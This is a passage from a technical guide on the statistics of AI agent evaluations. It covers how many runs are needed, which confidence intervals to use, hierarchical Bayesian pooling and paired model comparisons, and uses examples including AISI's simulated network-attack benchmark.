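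In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent could find a specialist scientific model and use it correctly, for instance to estimate the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information in the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

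In the three tasks where the specialist was stronger than the general model, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration made up about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, meaning completed runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. Among all completed runs, the figure was about 61%. The analysis first removed the differences between task averages, so the rest of the variance is between configurations and can't be used as task variance in the formula. The percentages also depend on which configurations the team chose. On the galaxy task, every completed run matched the specialist's score when the instructions contained a full recipe, but about nine in ten fell short of a genuine attempt when the instructions gave no extra information.

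*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one task in much greater depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never saw. Three agents each ran 52 times on two models. Among runs that followed the rules on data, the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings of agent and model lay within 0.0095 of each other. When two agents on the same model were compared by their averages over three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

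### How many runs separate two pass rates

Suppose two models have success probabilities p₁ and p₂ on one task, and the evaluator runs each of them n times. The difference between the observed pass rates has a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. Random error will carry the observed difference above that line 80% of the time if the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, and solving for n gives the number of runs per model:

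n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes 7.85 × 0.45/0.09, or about 40, runs per model. Distinguishing 20% from 30% takes 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290. The formula squares the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

| Success probabilities | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
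| 30% and 80% | 12 |
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |

Testing one of the two models on one task would cost $16,000 for 40 runs and $116,000 for 290, at the earlier estimate of $400 for one long network attack by Mythos Preview. The formula is a poor approximation when there are few runs, so the smallest number in the table is too low.

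With ten runs per model, the evaluator should use a test designed for small counts. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the models at least as unevenly as in the data. If one model succeeds three times and the other eight, the p-value is 0.070. If the other succeeds nine times, the p-value falls to 0.020, and the difference becomes significant at the 5% level.

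If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, a two-sided exact test on ten runs of each model will find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. The earlier example had 63% power because it treated the older model's rate as known and tested in only one direction. With the older model at 30%, the newer one would have to succeed about 95% of the time for the two-sided test to reach 80% power.

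A significant result from such a small study will also exaggerate the difference. With ten runs each, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the two pass rates differ by at least 50 points. If the true difference is 30 points, every significant result overstates it by at least 20 points.

The same reasoning applies to scores on a continuous scale. If both models have the same run-to-run standard deviation, the number of runs needed per model is about 16 × (standard deviation/difference)². Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied this rule to their flight task. Replacing the model with a larger one raised the average score by 0.0091, a gain that would take about 21 runs of each model to detect. Separating the best and worst agents on a single model would take about 39 runs of each agent on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. These were the widest differences visible in the data,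 and smaller ones would take more runs to detect. An evaluator should plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision.

These numbers also apply only to that one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same finished programs on flights from the following year, and the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.0027. Detecting this smaller advantage would have taken about 82 runs of each model instead of 21.

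Bjarnason and colleagues give comparable figures for their software benchmark. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. Each pass covers all 500 problems, so 36 passes are 18,000 runs per agent. The calculation treats the problems as fixed, so even that many runs would support a claim only about these 500 problems.

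For a claim about tasks of this kind, the evaluator needs Miller's more general formula, in which both models attempt the same n tasks and run k times on each:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²A/k + σ²B/k) / difference²

Here σ²A and σ²B are the run variances of the two models, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success probabilities. If one model were ahead by the same amount on every task, ω² would be zero. In Miller's illustration, ω² is 1/9. With that value and no run variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. With the same ω², a 500-task test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4 points, even with unlimited runs.

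### More tasks or more runs

If the evaluator can do 400 runs, the variances from the first example give very different standard errors for a claim about tasks of this kind.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 40 | 10.1 points |

The run variance contributes the same amount in every row because it is divided by the total number of runs. Only the contribution of the task variance changes, so spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible is always best if new tasks cost nothing. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume a task variance five times the run variance, a higher ratio than any they measured, but a ratio of two would give almost the same reduction.

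New tasks do cost something, especially simulated networks that specialists have to build. If every task costs the same to build and every run costs the same, the lowest standard error for a given budget comes from this many runs per task:

k = √[(cost of a task/cost of a run) × (run variance/task variance)]

Suppose a network costs $40,000 to build and each run costs $400. With the variances used above, the best number for an evaluator who will test only one model is about 11 runs per network. If ten models share the building cost, it falls to $4,000 per model and the best number is 3 or 4. Ten runs on a single expensive network can therefore be sensible, but the evaluator still needs more than one network to support a general claim.

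Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled. Forty hacking tasks set in five simulated networks could have the same problem, and adding tasks in a sixth network would probably reduce the standard error more than adding tasks in the first five.

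Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. When both models attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores, but each model's run-to-run variation remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers and found that in such comparisons the noise from generating answers typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs can then raise statistical power considerably. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and run variances of 1/6, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 with ten. With 40 tasks and the same assumptions, it falls from 30 points to 17.

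A pilot can show which approach suits a particular evaluation. If a few runs on each task nearly always agree, the rest of the budget should go to new tasks. But failing every pilot run of a task doesn't show that the model can never do it. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts fails three times in a row about half the time. As the earlier example of repeated attacks showed, a 20% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry.

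### Scoring partial progress

If only completion counts, an attempt at The Last Ones that stops at step 31 is a failure, as is one that stops at step 1. A partial-progress score gives credit for the share of steps completed or for intermediate goals. For a given average, pass/fail scores have the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1, so partial credit usually makes the average less noisy. In *cua-speedrun*, Astra got the same partial-credit score in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks.

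Partial scores can still vary widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, describes one model's three runs at a 28-point task involving expense claims and customer records. One run scored 0, another scored 19, and in the third the model stalled after finishing the first stage.

Partial credit can reduce noise without reducing the number of runs needed, because it can also shrink the difference between the models' scores. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each model has its own fixed chance of success at every step, and a run ends at the first failure. For a model that completes the attack 30% of the time, the standard deviation of a run's score is 46 points if only completion counts and 37 points if the score is the share of steps completed. A model that completes the attack 60% of the time scores 30 points higher when only completion counts, but only about 20 points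 higher on the share of steps. Telling the two models apart therefore takes about 45 runs per model with the step score, compared with 40 with the completion score.

Partial credit helps much more when completions are rare. Under the same assumptions, telling a 1% completion rate from a 5% rate takes about 280 runs per model if only completions count, but about 90 if the evaluator counts steps. Most runs would end without a completion, but the evaluator could still see from the step counts which model tends to get further.

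Each run counts as one observation because its steps depend on one another. A run that fails early never reaches the later steps, and a good early decision can help with many of them. Ten runs of a 32-step attack therefore give ten scores, not 320, and an evaluator who computes the standard error from 320 steps repeats the pooling mistake.

A partial score also measures something different from a completion rate. Suppose one model always reaches step 24 of 32 and gets stuck there, while another finishes the attack in three runs out of ten and otherwise stops at step 10. The first averages 75% of the steps and the second about 52%, yet only the second can take over the network. The models' ranking can also depend on how the designer divides the attack into steps, since splitting an easy stage into five parts gives more credit for it. If the danger threshold concerns completed attacks, the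 evaluator has to base the number of runs on how precisely the completion rate must be estimated. The step score can serve as an early sign of progress if the evaluator specifies it as a separate measure before the first run.

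## Intervals for one model from few runs

When a model fails all ten of its runs at a task, the textbook 95% interval goes from 0% to 0%. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, so a rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Taken literally, this interval would mean that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. With one success in ten runs, the interval starts at −9%, which is impossible for a pass rate.

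The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal (bell) curve. It also requires the observed rate to be close enough to the true rate to give the right standard error. Neither condition is safe to assume with ten pass/fail results. Standard software can compute better intervals in a line or two of code.

### Three intervals for ten runs

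The Wilson interval contains every probability p for which the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself instead of from the data. For three successes in ten, the upper end is 60.3%. If that were the true rate, the standard error would be 15.5 points, and the observed 30% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors below it. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the formula is:

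[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For three in ten this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or 10.8% to 60.3%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. For three successes in ten runs, it extends from 6.7% to 65.2%. At a true success rate of 6.7%, the probability of three or more successes would be 2.5%, and at 65.2%, the probability of three or fewer would also be 2.5%.

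The third option is a credible interval. A uniform prior treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the runs. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. For three successes in ten runs this is Beta(4, 8), and its middle 95%, the credible interval, runs from 10.9% to 61.0%. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives the probability that a particular claim is true. Under this prior, for example, there is a 71% probability that the model's success rate is above 25%.

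The last two columns of the table show coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate. The same calculation gave 84% for the textbook interval earlier.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Coverage, true rate 5% | Coverage, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 40% | 84% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 91% | 92% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 91% | 92% |
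| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 99% | 99% |

If the true rate is 5%, six in ten studies will have no successes, and the textbook interval will exclude the true rate in all of them.

Clopper-Pearson coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually well above that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but falls below it at some rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a low of 89%, for 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Coverage can be even lower when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. With ten runs and a true rate of 1.7%, it is 84%, because a single success raises the lower end of the interval to 1.8%, above the true rate.

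The Wilson interval is a good default for describing what a model can generally do. Clopper-Pearson is better for claiming that a model is below a danger threshold, because the evaluator needs an upper limit that holds at the stated confidence level whatever the true rate is.

### Simulations and a partial reply

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At every size, the textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than stated. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained it about as often as stated.

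Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less often than they should. The bootstrap draws many new datasets at random from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If all ten observed results are failures, every new dataset is also ten failures, so the interval has zero width.

The test favours the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When the team generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the case for it doesn't depend on this match.

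*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to Bowyer and colleagues, and it mostly agrees with them. Based on simulations with 15 to 100 items, partly on samples from real benchmarks, Arawjo also favoured the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere. The papers disagree on how to compare two models on the same items. In Arawjo's simulations, an older non-Bayesian method did this better than the one Bowyer and colleagues proposed.

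Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out many agentic evaluations. This minimum protects users from reading too much into tiny samples, but the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for any number of independent runs, so even ten runs give a valid interval, with its width as the main finding.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gave three models 18 runs each at a task that involved programming four attack algorithms from written descriptions. GPT-4o failed 39% of its runs, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed every run, which the paper calls perfect fidelity, but the Wilson interval for each model's failure rate still extends from 0% to 18%.

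### When the model never succeeds

An evaluator who only needs to know how high the success rate could be can put the whole 5% error on one side of the interval. If all n runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% probability, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

| Runs, all failures | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the success rate | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

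For a larger number of runs, n, the limit is close to 3 divided by n. Excluding a success rate of 5% takes 59 straight failures, and excluding 1% takes 299. At $400 for each long network attack, those runs would cost about $24,000 and $120,000.

One lucky success ruins a plan that requires 59 straight failures. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the 5% threshold, would fail all 59 runs only 55% of the time. The evaluator can instead plan 124 runs and accept up to two successes. The chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 5% rate is still just under 5%, but a model with a 1% rate would now be cleared 87% of the time.

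Almost all agentic evaluations have too few runs to measure very low rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 trials without a harmful output. This result excludes a rate of 1% but barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is only about 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one. The difference between those two rates could still matter for a model that receives millions of requests.

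An evaluator who tests a model for several capabilities has several chances to conclude wrongly that it lacks one. Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With five capabilities and an overall error of 5%, each test is allowed a 1% error, and ruling out a 5% success rate takes 90 straight failures instead of the 59 needed when testing one capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out this correction for negative findings, along with an alternative, the Simes correction.

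### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Adding runs after a success raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose an evaluator starts with 59 runs, extends the test to 93 after one success, and extends it to 124 after two. An ordinary 95% upper limit would exclude a 5% success rate at each of those points, so each check on its own has an error rate of at most 5%. But the evaluator gets three chances to pass the model, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would be cleared 9% of the time.

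A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, such as 5% and 1%. After every run, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under the lower rate than under the higher one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. If the evaluator rules out the 5% rate only when the ratio reaches 20, a model with that rate has at most a 5% chance of ever having it ruled out, however long the test continues. The test also ends if the ratio falls to a lower limit, such as one fifth, because the results then favor the 5% rate.

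With these numbers, the evaluator can stop after 73 straight failures, and each success adds about 40 runs. If the model can't do the task, the test takes 73 runs, 41% fewer than the 124 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on the fixed plan used for comparison. An evaluator who was sure that no success would occur could have planned 59 runs. The extra 14 runs allow the evaluator to continue testing after a success.

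Sequential tests also take longer, since the evaluator has to see each result before deciding whether to continue. At ten hours per run, 73 runs in sequence would take a month. Running them in parallel batches of ten, and checking after each batch, would cut this to about 80 hours and add at most nine runs.

A related approach stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, which *CELEUS* (2026) defines as an interval 5 points wide. In tests on real benchmark data, the interval at the stopping point missed the true score less than 5% of the time. This rule suits question sets with thousands of items better than network attacks, where reaching that width could take more than a thousand runs.

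### Milestones and expert help

Before models could finish many long tasks, researchers looked for ways to estimate success rates without seeing any successes. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed using milestones to divide a task into stages. The evaluator starts runs at each stage, as if the model had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the stages' success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task.

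Testing each stage separately can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose an attack has two stages of equal length and the model completes each 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1%. Fifty runs from the beginning would all fail 60% of the time, and the standard error of the estimate would be 1.4 percentage points. Fifty runs at each stage take no more compute than 50 full-length runs and reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

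The product equals the true success rate only if every successful run passes through the same stages in the same order. If the milestone estimate is 1% but the model also completes the attack by another route 3% of the time, the true rate is about 4%. Researchers found this bias when they tried the method on ten purpose-built tasks. The estimates fitted well when a success counted only if the model had followed every step in order. When a correct final answer was enough, the method underestimated success, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks.

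Starting a later stage from a human-written solution to the earlier stages can also distort the result, because that solution may be easier or harder to continue from than the model's own work. In one of the ten tasks, this gave an estimate of 4.3% when the true rate was 1%.

For stages that the model never completed, Phuong and colleagues used expert help. At each step, the model generated N possible actions, ranked by the probability it assigned them, and an expert chose the first one likely to make progress. Choosing the action in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and they converted a total of b bits into a success probability of 2^(−b).

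These probabilities are hard to take literally. Even if the expert always accepts the model's top choice, every action counts as one bit of help and halves the estimate. Ten steps that the model would complete without help therefore reduce the estimated success rate to about 1 in 1,000. The amount of help may still show that one model is getting closer to completing a task than another, but it can't support an upper limit on the success rate.

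### Tasks that share a network

The intervals so far are for a single task. An evaluator with many tasks also has to account for related ones, such as the 40 hacking tasks in five simulated networks mentioned earlier. Suppose each network has eight tasks and the evaluator runs each task once. The model solves 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0 tasks in the five networks, or 16 out of 40 (40%). Treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, which is too small because the results clearly depend on the network.

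Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every result, adds up these deviations within each network, and squares the totals. An average network would have 3.2 successes, so the totals are 3.8, 1.8, −0.2, −2.2 and −3.2. Their squares add up to 32.8. Dividing by 40² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 14.3 points, nearly twice the ordinary standard error. If the results within a network were unrelated, positive and negative deviations would mostly cancel and the two standard errors would be close.

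The cluster bootstrap applies the same idea by simulation:

1. Draw five networks at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all eight results from every network drawn, and calculate the average.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the averages.

In this example the interval is 13% to 68%. Drawing individual tasks instead would break up the networks and give an interval about half as wide.

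Evaluations can have more than two levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a bootstrap for agents that operate ordinary software. The bootstrap redraws the scenarios within each app, then the configurations within each scenario, then the runs. The paper warns that redrawing only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty. The bootstrap does not redraw the apps, so its interval describes performance only on the apps tested.

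Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters. The usual small-sample adjustment for five networks increases the standard error to 16.0 points and the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. The interval then runs from 0% to 84%, so the 40 tasks provide very little information about networks in general. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small simulated evaluations, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than they should, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. As before, they generated the data from the same kind of model they used to analyse it.

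### Partial pooling

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between analysing each network separately and treating all runs as equivalent. It assumes that each network has its own success probability, and that these probabilities come from a common distribution whose average and spread are unknown. A prior describes which averages and spreads were plausible before the runs. Software then estimates the success probabilities, the average and the spread together, usually by drawing thousands of random samples from the posterior.

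The effect is called partial pooling, and a simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model attacks networks A, B and C ten times each and succeeds five, three and one times. The average success rate is 30%, and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Subtracting the part of that spread due to chance variation between runs, as in the earlier estimate of task variance, leaves a standard deviation of about 14 points for the true rates. A Beta(3, 7) distribution has nearly the same average and spread. Using it as the prior for a network is equivalent to adding ten runs with three successes. Now suppose the budget allows only two runs on a fourth network, D, and the model succeeds in both.

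| Network | Result | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 50% | 40% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 1 of 10 | 10% | 20% |
| D | 2 of 2 | 100% | 42% |

D's estimate moves furthest because its two runs are little evidence compared with the results from the other networks. Its 95% credible interval is 17% to 69%, rather than the 29% to 99% given by a uniform prior. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar Beta model and also finds that it reduces the noise a task with few questions adds to the overall score.

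This simple version treats the 30% average and the 14-point spread as known. A full hierarchical model also allows for uncertainty about both, so its intervals are wider.

Partial pooling can hide a danger because it pulls unusual results toward the average. If D has a weakness that the model can always exploit, 42% is a serious underestimate, and even ten successes in ten runs would raise the estimate only to 65%. The method assumes that the evaluator has no reason to expect D to differ from the others. If D is the only hospital network, or the only one without up-to-date defences, the evaluator should include that difference in the statistical model or report D separately.

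### HiBayES and a comparison of four methods

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package that AISI researchers developed for this kind of analysis. It is designed for evaluations with little data, for instance fewer than 20 data points each. The evaluator converts the success probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and models the result as a sum of terms for the model, the domain, the task difficulty or the reasoning effort. Each term can have its own hierarchy, such as questions within subjects. The software estimates all the terms with credible intervals and compares versions of the statistical model using a measure of predictive accuracy.

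Luettgau and colleagues argue that danger thresholds need posterior estimates. If a policy sets a threshold at 25% correct answers, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% shouldn't lead to opposite decisions. A posterior gives the probability that the model is above the threshold, and the policy can set a maximum for that probability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes three uses of the method on public benchmarks. The first estimated a single model's overall performance from benchmarks of different sizes. The second compared two models and found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, so the main gain was a fuller account of the uncertainty. The third used GAIA, where models tended to solve a given task either every time or never. A version that let success probabilities vary beyond ordinary chance fitted these results better than one that did not. *Knowing When to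 Stop* (2026) used HiBayES to test whether evaluations cut short by a stopping rule led to the same conclusions as the full 2,000 trials.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, from 2026, compared four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. On question sets and an agentic benchmark, the two methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agentic benchmark. Their estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

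The factor of four applies to the effect of reasoning effort on one agentic benchmark, and it doesn't mean that an evaluator needs only a quarter of the runs. More stable estimates also aren't necessarily more accurate, because a prior adds stability by pulling estimates toward the same place each time. An estimate that didn't use the data at all would be perfectly stable. On the question sets, though, the study also found less bias.

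In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared a related statistical model with simple averages for 22 language models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that the statistical model gave similar scores with narrower intervals but required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian methods when data are sparse, but its results also show that estimates can depend heavily on the method. Its Bayesian analysis attributed 1% to 11% of the variation in agent scores to particular models doing better on particular tasks, while another method attributed 40% to 57%.

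### What the prior contributes

A uniform prior is equivalent to adding two runs, one success and one failure, so it has little influence even with ten results. Stronger priors can change the conclusion. The table gives the 95% upper credible bound on the success rate after 10 or 100 straight failures.

| Prior | After 0 of 10 | After 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24% | 2.9% |
| Average of 5%, worth 20 runs | 10% | 2.5% |
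| Average of 30%, worth 10 runs | 30% | 5.7% |

With the second prior, an evaluator could report after ten failures that the success rate is probably below 10%, but the prior would contribute twice as much evidence as the runs. The third prior might describe a model whose predecessor succeeded 30% of the time. With that prior, the same ten failures rule out very little. After 100 failures, the upper limits under all three priors are below 6%.

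Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but only if its information is right. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) likewise allows an evaluator to reuse earlier evidence when this is justified. Before claiming that a model is safe, a reasonable precaution is to check that the claim still holds under a prior that gives most weight to the new model being at least as capable as its predecessor.

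Results from earlier models can also supply information about the tasks. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, had six OpenAI models answer 50 questions ten times each, then used the results to place new models between them. Success on a question that only the strongest models could answer counted for more than success on an easy one. With 20 questions, the most likely position had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, that probability was below 50% for DeepSeek-R1. The approach assumes that the same questions are hard for new models as for old ones, which is doubtful for a model with an unusual mix of abilities.

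In a hierarchical model, the prior that matters most may be the one for the spread between tasks. That spread controls how far each result moves toward the average, but three networks provide little information about it. In the earlier example, the common distribution had the weight of ten runs, which gave network D an estimate of 42%. The estimate would be 65% with a weight of two runs and 33% with a weight of forty. An evaluator with three or four networks should report how the estimates change under different priors for the spread. If they change this much, only data from more networks can determine how much to pool.

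## Testing whether one model is more capable than another

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose model A answers 58% of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 50% of a different 400. Their 95% confidence intervals, 53% to 63% and 45% to 55%, overlap. But the 95% interval for the difference between their scores is 1 to 15 percentage points, which excludes zero, so A's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

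### The interval for the difference

Comparing two models requires a single confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between independent scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. This is smaller than SE_A + SE_B because the two scores seldom have large chance errors in opposite directions in the same study.

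When the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as either. The difference is therefore significant once the scores are 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart. The separate intervals overlap until the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. Any difference between those two values is significant even though the intervals overlap.

An evaluator who calls two models different only when their confidence intervals don't overlap is using a much stricter test than intended. Two equally capable models would be judged different 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. A study planned for 80% power would have only 51%, so it would miss more real increases in dangerous capability.

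If one model's whole confidence interval lies above another's, it is reasonable to conclude that the first model is better. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which ranks language models by accuracy and length of reasoning, applies this rule. Overlapping intervals, however, don't show that two models are equal. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) compares two entries in a Basque-language contest with intervals of 50.3% to 64.0% and 47.5% to 61.4%, and concludes that their underlying scores are likely the same. If the entries were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about −7 to +12 points, so one entry could be far better than the other.

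Some readers make the opposite mistake and check whether one model's score falls outside the other model's interval. A gap of only 1.96 standard errors passes this check, and two equally capable models would differ by at least that much 17% of the time.

### Paired comparisons

When two models attempt the same tasks, their scores are correlated because a hard task tends to lower both. A paired comparison accounts for this correlation. In the invented example below, each model attempts each of eight tasks ten times.

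| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Difference (points) | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | −10 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Miller's paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here it is 20/√8, or 7.1 points. With eight tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval for A's lead is 3 to 37 points.

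An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate each model's standard error from the spread of its own pass rates, getting 12.2 and 11.7 points. The difference between the models would then have a standard error of 16.9 points and an interval of −16 to 56 points. The models' separate intervals, 31% to 89% and 12% to 68%, overlap over most of their length, even though the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

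The paired standard error also equals √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r), where r is the correlation between the models' scores across tasks (0.83 in the example). Someone outside the company can't calculate the paired interval from the two published standard errors alone. They can still use the unpaired interval, but it will be too wide if r is positive, and Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models.

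His illustration compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a coding test and a multilingual school mathematics test, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a harder mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The harder mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has only 164. The multilingual test has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of 250 problems, and treating them all as independent would have made Dreadnought's lead look significant. When tasks share a network or a source text, the evaluator should therefore take the paired differences first and then cluster them.

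Pairing helps little when r is close to zero. This happens when different tasks are hard for the two models, or when run-to-run variation makes it difficult to see which tasks are hard for both. Suppose the task variance is 0.10 and the run variance 0.12, as in the earlier planning example, and the models' true success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference by 20% with one run per task and by 47% with ten.

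If each model runs only once on each task, the tasks that both solve or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. Suppose the models disagree on 11 of 40 tasks, and A solves nine of them. Eleven coin flips would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 6.5% of the time, so A's lead falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Adding thirty easy tasks that both models solve wouldn't change that p-value.

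If an evaluation has only one task, the two models' runs can't be paired. One model's third attempt at a simulated network has no connection to the other model's third attempt, so the two sets of runs are independent samples.

### The Last Ones, April and May 2026

AISI's results on The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, are a comparison of this kind. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had finished it. At the end of that month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in two of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten. The May post also gave GPT-5.5 three of ten instead of two, without explaining the change.

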